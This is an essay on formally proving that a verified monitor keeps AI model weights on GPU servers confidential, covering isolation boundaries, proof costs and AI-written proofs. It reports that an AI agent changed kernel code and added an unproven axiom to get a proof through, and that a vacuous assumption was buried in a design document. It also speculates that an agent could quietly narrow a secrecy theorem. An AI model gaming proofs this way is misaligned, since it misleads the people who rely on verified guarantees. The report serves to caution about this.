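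The cheaper boundary doesn't prevent changes to the model or ensure that the Gate receives genuine answers rather than weights encoded as tokens. A compromised driver could also crash the server, since the seL4 Foundation warns that on some machines writing to a read-only device register can halt the whole system.

How much this matters depends on who shares the GPUs. If two companies use four GPUs each on the same server, the monitor could give each company its own Weights domain and Gate. The theorem would then guarantee that their weights stay separate, as long as the two groups of GPUs couldn't exchange data over NVLink. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the IOMMU, so the proof would have to assume that the switches between the GPUs, and the software that configures those switches, keep the groups separate.

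If two models share one GPU, they belong to the same domain, and the theorem doesn't rule out one model's program reading the other's weights. Separating them would require the larger proof. The same problem arises when a GPU moves from one company to another, because the monitor can't check that the GPU's memory is empty. The owner would have to either trust the firmware to clear the memory or cut the power until it loses its contents.

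Even the larger proof wouldn't show that customers who use the same model are isolated from each other. For efficiency, serving programs usually combine requests from many customers and process them in one step. A single compute kernel then handles all their data, so a proof about page tables can't rule out leaks between customers. Someone would have to verify the serving program and the compute kernels too, or give each customer separate GPUs.

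An owner whose main concern is theft of one model's weights should put the whole GPU inside the boundary. The larger proof makes sense mainly for a cloud provider that wants to split single GPUs between customers who don't trust each other.

### The dispute over proofs

Murray and colleagues, writing about kernels rather than AI systems, argue that a proof rules out whole classes of attack, and that checking its assumptions is much simpler than showing directly that no information leaks. The argument is especially strong for model weights because a proof also covers unreported flaws. RAND expects the most capable attackers to know of such flaws, and AI models are getting good at finding more.

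Checking the assumptions is simple, however, only if they are few and easy to check. On a weight server, seven of the ten need extra work, and some of that work, such as verifying IOMMU control on x86, would be a research project. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that, apart from a few changes to the code, their proof made seL4 "no more secure than it was to begin with". The proof provided evidence of security, and an owner with a limited budget might prefer to spend the money on another barrier.

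The sceptical argument most relevant to weights comes from RAND, which advises against relying on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points from SL4 upward. Past failures support this advice, and Murray and colleagues themselves describe the history of computer security as "littered" with proofs that later attacks broke.

A sceptic can also point out that limiting the server's bandwidth is simpler than verifying its kernel. If the server's only outgoing cable carries one megabit a second, a terabyte of weights takes about three months to leave, whatever the software does.

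But a bandwidth cap limits only the amount of data that leaves, and a decryption key would pass through that cable in less than a millisecond. The cap must also leave room for ordinary answers, which take at least 17 megabits a second for a service that sends a million tokens a second. Unlike a cable, a verified monitor could force every answer through a Gate that counts each customer's tokens and stops unusual traffic.

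Moving the protection into hardware doesn't always remove the need to trust software, as SGX suggests. RAND's advice is more convincing for simple devices such as the capped cable, which have no hidden program that could have bugs.

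## What does such a proof cost, and how is AI changing that?

Until recently, proving that a kernel keeps data confidential took experts several years, most of which went into proving that the code was correct. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In 2026, two researchers at MIT used AI agents to verify a small multicore kernel in 102 days. Their proof doesn't cover confidentiality, and as far as public sources show, AI has not yet produced a confidentiality proof for any kernel. There is little evidence that AI has reduced the rest of the work, which is choosing the right specification, modelling hardware such as GPUs and checking that the assumptions hold.

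### The effort behind the existing proofs

| Work | Code covered | Proof | Time | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, correctness (2009) | About 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 25 person-years | Frameworks that the team developed |
| seL4, confidentiality (2013) | 8,830 lines of C | 27,756 lines | About 51 person-months | seL4's correctness and integrity proofs |
| CertiKOS | About 3,350 lines (single-core) or 6,500 (multicore) | Written by hand | Several person-years | The verified compiler CompCert |
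| Komodo, letting enclaves grow | One new feature | Annotations for a solver | About 6 person-months | The existing monitor and its proofs |
| NiStar | 3,155 lines | Left to a solver | 72 minutes of computing | Nickel's general proofs |
| Komodo on RISC-V | The monitor's binary | Left to a solver | About 13 minutes of computing | Serval and Komodo's design |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | About 1.6 million lines | 102 days, with AI agents | An existing proof framework and RISC-V model |

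The times measure different things. For NiStar and the RISC-V version of Komodo, they cover only the solver's running time, not the time people spent designing an interface it could handle. The CertiKOS estimate comes from *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gives no exact figure. Murray and colleagues put seL4's correctness proof at 25 person-years, while Heiser counts 11 because he leaves out the frameworks that later projects could reuse.

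Heiser adds that this is no more than developers spend on high-assurance software built traditionally, without a proof. But he thinks only software that many projects can reuse justifies the expense. A weight server's monitor might qualify, since every server in a fleet could run the same one.

### Why secrecy cost less than correctness

The confidentiality proof for seL4 took just over four person-years, about a sixth of the effort for the correctness proof, mainly because the team could work on the kernel's short specification instead of its C code. Sewell and colleagues proved integrity in 10 person-months and estimated that proving it directly on the C code would have taken about as long as the original correctness proof. Murray and colleagues expected proving confidentiality on the C code to take even longer.

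The correctness proof had also established many invariants of the kernel's data. Much of the original 25 person-years went into these, and the confidentiality proof used them directly.

Of the 51 person-months, about 2 went to the new scheduler, 23 to removing open choices from the specification and 26 to the confidentiality proofs. So almost half the effort went into getting the specification into a form that could be secure.

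On x86-64, seL4 has a correctness proof but no confidentiality proof. This is mildly encouraging, because the missing proof is the one that takes less work. A weight server would still need new correctness proofs that cover several cores and an IOMMU.

According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work. If it could be split into ten equal parts and each verified separately, it would take only ten times the work. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the separate specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the single one. A microkernel is also hard to split, because its functions depend heavily on each other.

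This is another reason to leave the GPU's driver and firmware, with their very large interface, outside the proof. The release gate, by contrast, could be small enough to verify automatically. Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify simple programs of under 500 lines running on seL4, because the kernel already guarantees that other programs can't interfere with them. A gate that only counts and forwards tokens could be about that size.

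### Keeping a proof current

A proof covers one version of the code, so every change to a verified kernel requires work on its proofs. The seL4 kernel has grown to only 10,000–12,000 lines, but Heiser puts its proofs at well over a million lines, at least five times the original amount, and they now cover more processors and properties.

Extending the proofs to each new processor architecture takes a long time. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft finished the correctness proof in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026, although seL4's first confidentiality proof dated from 2013. These dates show elapsed time rather than effort, since the company worked on other seL4 proofs in the same period. One was the correctness proof for the kernel's mixed-criticality version, which Proofcraft finished on RISC-V in June 2026 after years of work. It then had to start porting that proof to Arm.

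Even a change that adds no features can take a lot of work. Sison's team found that tracking memory addresses broke seL4's existing proofs in hundreds of places.

The choice of boundary also affects how much work the proof takes to maintain. If the whole GPU belongs to the secret domain, the owner can install a new driver or serving program without changing the proof, because the proof assumes that software is hostile. If the proof covers the driver and firmware, somebody has to repair it after every update. An owner might then put off security fixes to keep the proof valid, which would defeat the proof's purpose.

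### Language models on seL4's theorems

The seL4 proofs make a good test for language models, because Isabelle either accepts a proof or rejects it. GPT-4 had the best result in an earlier project called Selene, proving 27.06% of 340 theorems. A model from Zhang and colleagues proved 51.67% of 660 theorems, drawn from all ten categories of the seL4 proofs. It has only 7 billion parameters, so a company can run it on its own machines without sending its code elsewhere.

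The model's training data contained about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what the step achieves, but excluded the proofs of the test theorems. For each test, the model received a theorem with relevant definitions and previously proved lemmas, and wrote a whole proof without using Isabelle along the way.

The two percentages come from different sets of theorems, so they measure progress only roughly. People had already chosen the theorems and proved the lemmas, and that work is a large part of verifying a new system.

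But these results understate what AI can now do. *PROMISE* (2026) also used older models, such as GPT-4.1, to search for proofs of 223 seL4 theorems one step at a time. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a similar search, in which Isabelle runs each proposed step and other tools discard dead ends.

Newer models can take on whole projects. Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prove that one stage of a verified compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She guided the agent but wrote none of the proof, which took 94.5 hours and came to about 6,000 lines. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related proof of 4,200 lines, but the agent used their proof as a template.

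### A kernel in 102 days

The AI-assisted proof most relevant to a weight server is for xv6, the small teaching system on which Hyperkernel was based. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich verified it with Claude Code. They designed the method and its main layers themselves, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of the paper. The work took 102 days, which is less than seven person-months if both of them worked on nothing else.

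The theorem covers the compiled kernel running on eight cores, including its start-up code, interrupts and a disk controller that uses DMA. It therefore avoids several assumptions that are hard to meet on a weight server, most importantly that the kernel runs on a single core. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. But the modelled computer has only a few simple devices, and the theorem doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another.

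AI also made the proofs much easier to maintain. They are about the binary, so they can break when recompiling after even a small change moves instructions and addresses throughout the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair the proofs each time, but an agent did it within several hours.

Changing a specification was much slower, because it required changes to many other files, and the researchers often found what was missing one failed proof at a time. Agents were also poor at finding useful abstractions. In the file system, they reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks and could not finish the proofs until the researchers made them work with files and directories.

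Some failures were harder to notice. One agent could not verify a function because of a bug it had not spotted, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. In another case, a theorem about surviving power failures assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it guaranteed nothing about the data on the old one. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

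A confidentiality proof would be especially vulnerable to this. If the forgotten status register kept an agent from proving nonleakage for the one-bit server, the agent could leave that register out of the Network's view. The checker would accept the proof, and a person would have to notice that the theorem no longer covered the leak.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest set of AI-written proofs about software comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), co-written by Zeldovich, presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

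A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It runs a function on an input and reports a fault if the program crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved the statements for all inputs up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

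The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, but not other ways of calling the same libraries. They apply to machine code for RISC-V processors, so they don't require trusting the compiler, but they rely on a model of the processor and of Linux.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly called Coq), or about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with about 180 for xv6. Different proof styles may explain some of the gap, but a kernel is also harder to verify because it has to deal with several cores and with programs that may do anything.

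Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a separate test, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Following the standard is a much richer property than not crashing, though here too other people had already written down what the code should do.

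### From one run to two

A secrecy theorem compares pairs of runs, while a no-crash theorem considers each run separately, so a server could pass a no-crash check and still leak its secret. The two runs in a pair may take different branches because their secrets differ, and a secrecy proof must show that the Network can't detect the difference. The proof must also cover everything hostile programs might do between kernel calls, whereas a fuzz test runs one known program from start to finish.

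For short programs, self-composition can turn a claim about two runs into a claim about a single run. The programmer writes a test that runs the code twice, with the same permitted inputs but different secrets, and asserts that the outputs match. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem cover failed assertions, so their method might extend to a release gate. The test could give two copies of the gate the same token but different data in the rest of the memory they can read, then assert that both send the same bytes. This is an inference from their method, and they don't report trying it.

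A whole kernel is harder, but the unwinding conditions reduce its secrecy theorem to statements about single steps. Proving hundreds of such statements is the kind of work AI now does well. I therefore expect AI to cut most of the 26 person-months that seL4's confidentiality proofs took, once somebody has defined the policy, the views and the specification.

### The costs that remain

Some evidence suggests that AI can write specifications too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude on CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model must specify programs, write them and prove them correct. Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, and for 81.3% they also passed the benchmark's formal comparison.

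Real systems seem to be much harder. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they cite independent tests. In one, leading AI models' specifications of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. When the testers asked Claude to specify one program's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent, the result passed every check but had little to do with the program. Claude had essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper.

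Another of their examples shows how a false statement can become provable. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 45. A model that had to formalise the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and the checker accepts it. A secrecy theorem would be equally easy to prove, and useless, if no real server met its assumptions.

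For GPUs, the missing source code may become less of an obstacle. The proofs for xv6 and the 123 libraries are about RISC-V machine code, and NVIDIA's control processors also use RISC-V. If outsiders could read the firmware's binary, AI might be able to prove things about it. They would still need a formal model of what the GPU does when the firmware writes to a register, and most of those registers are undocumented. An AI asked to write that model might describe a typical GPU instead of the one in the server.

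Even a well-maintained hardware model can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a fault in RISC-V International's official processor model, in which one core could bring back a page-table entry that another core had just removed. They noticed the fault because it blocked a proof. If it had made the model safer than real processors, the proof would have succeeded and they might never have found it.

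Many of the remaining assumptions are about the particular machine that runs the software. AI can help audit boot code or write a memory test, but no proof can establish that a rented server's PCIe switches send every request through the IOMMU, or that its memory resists Rowhammer. Someone has to test the hardware, and test it again when the provider replaces a part.
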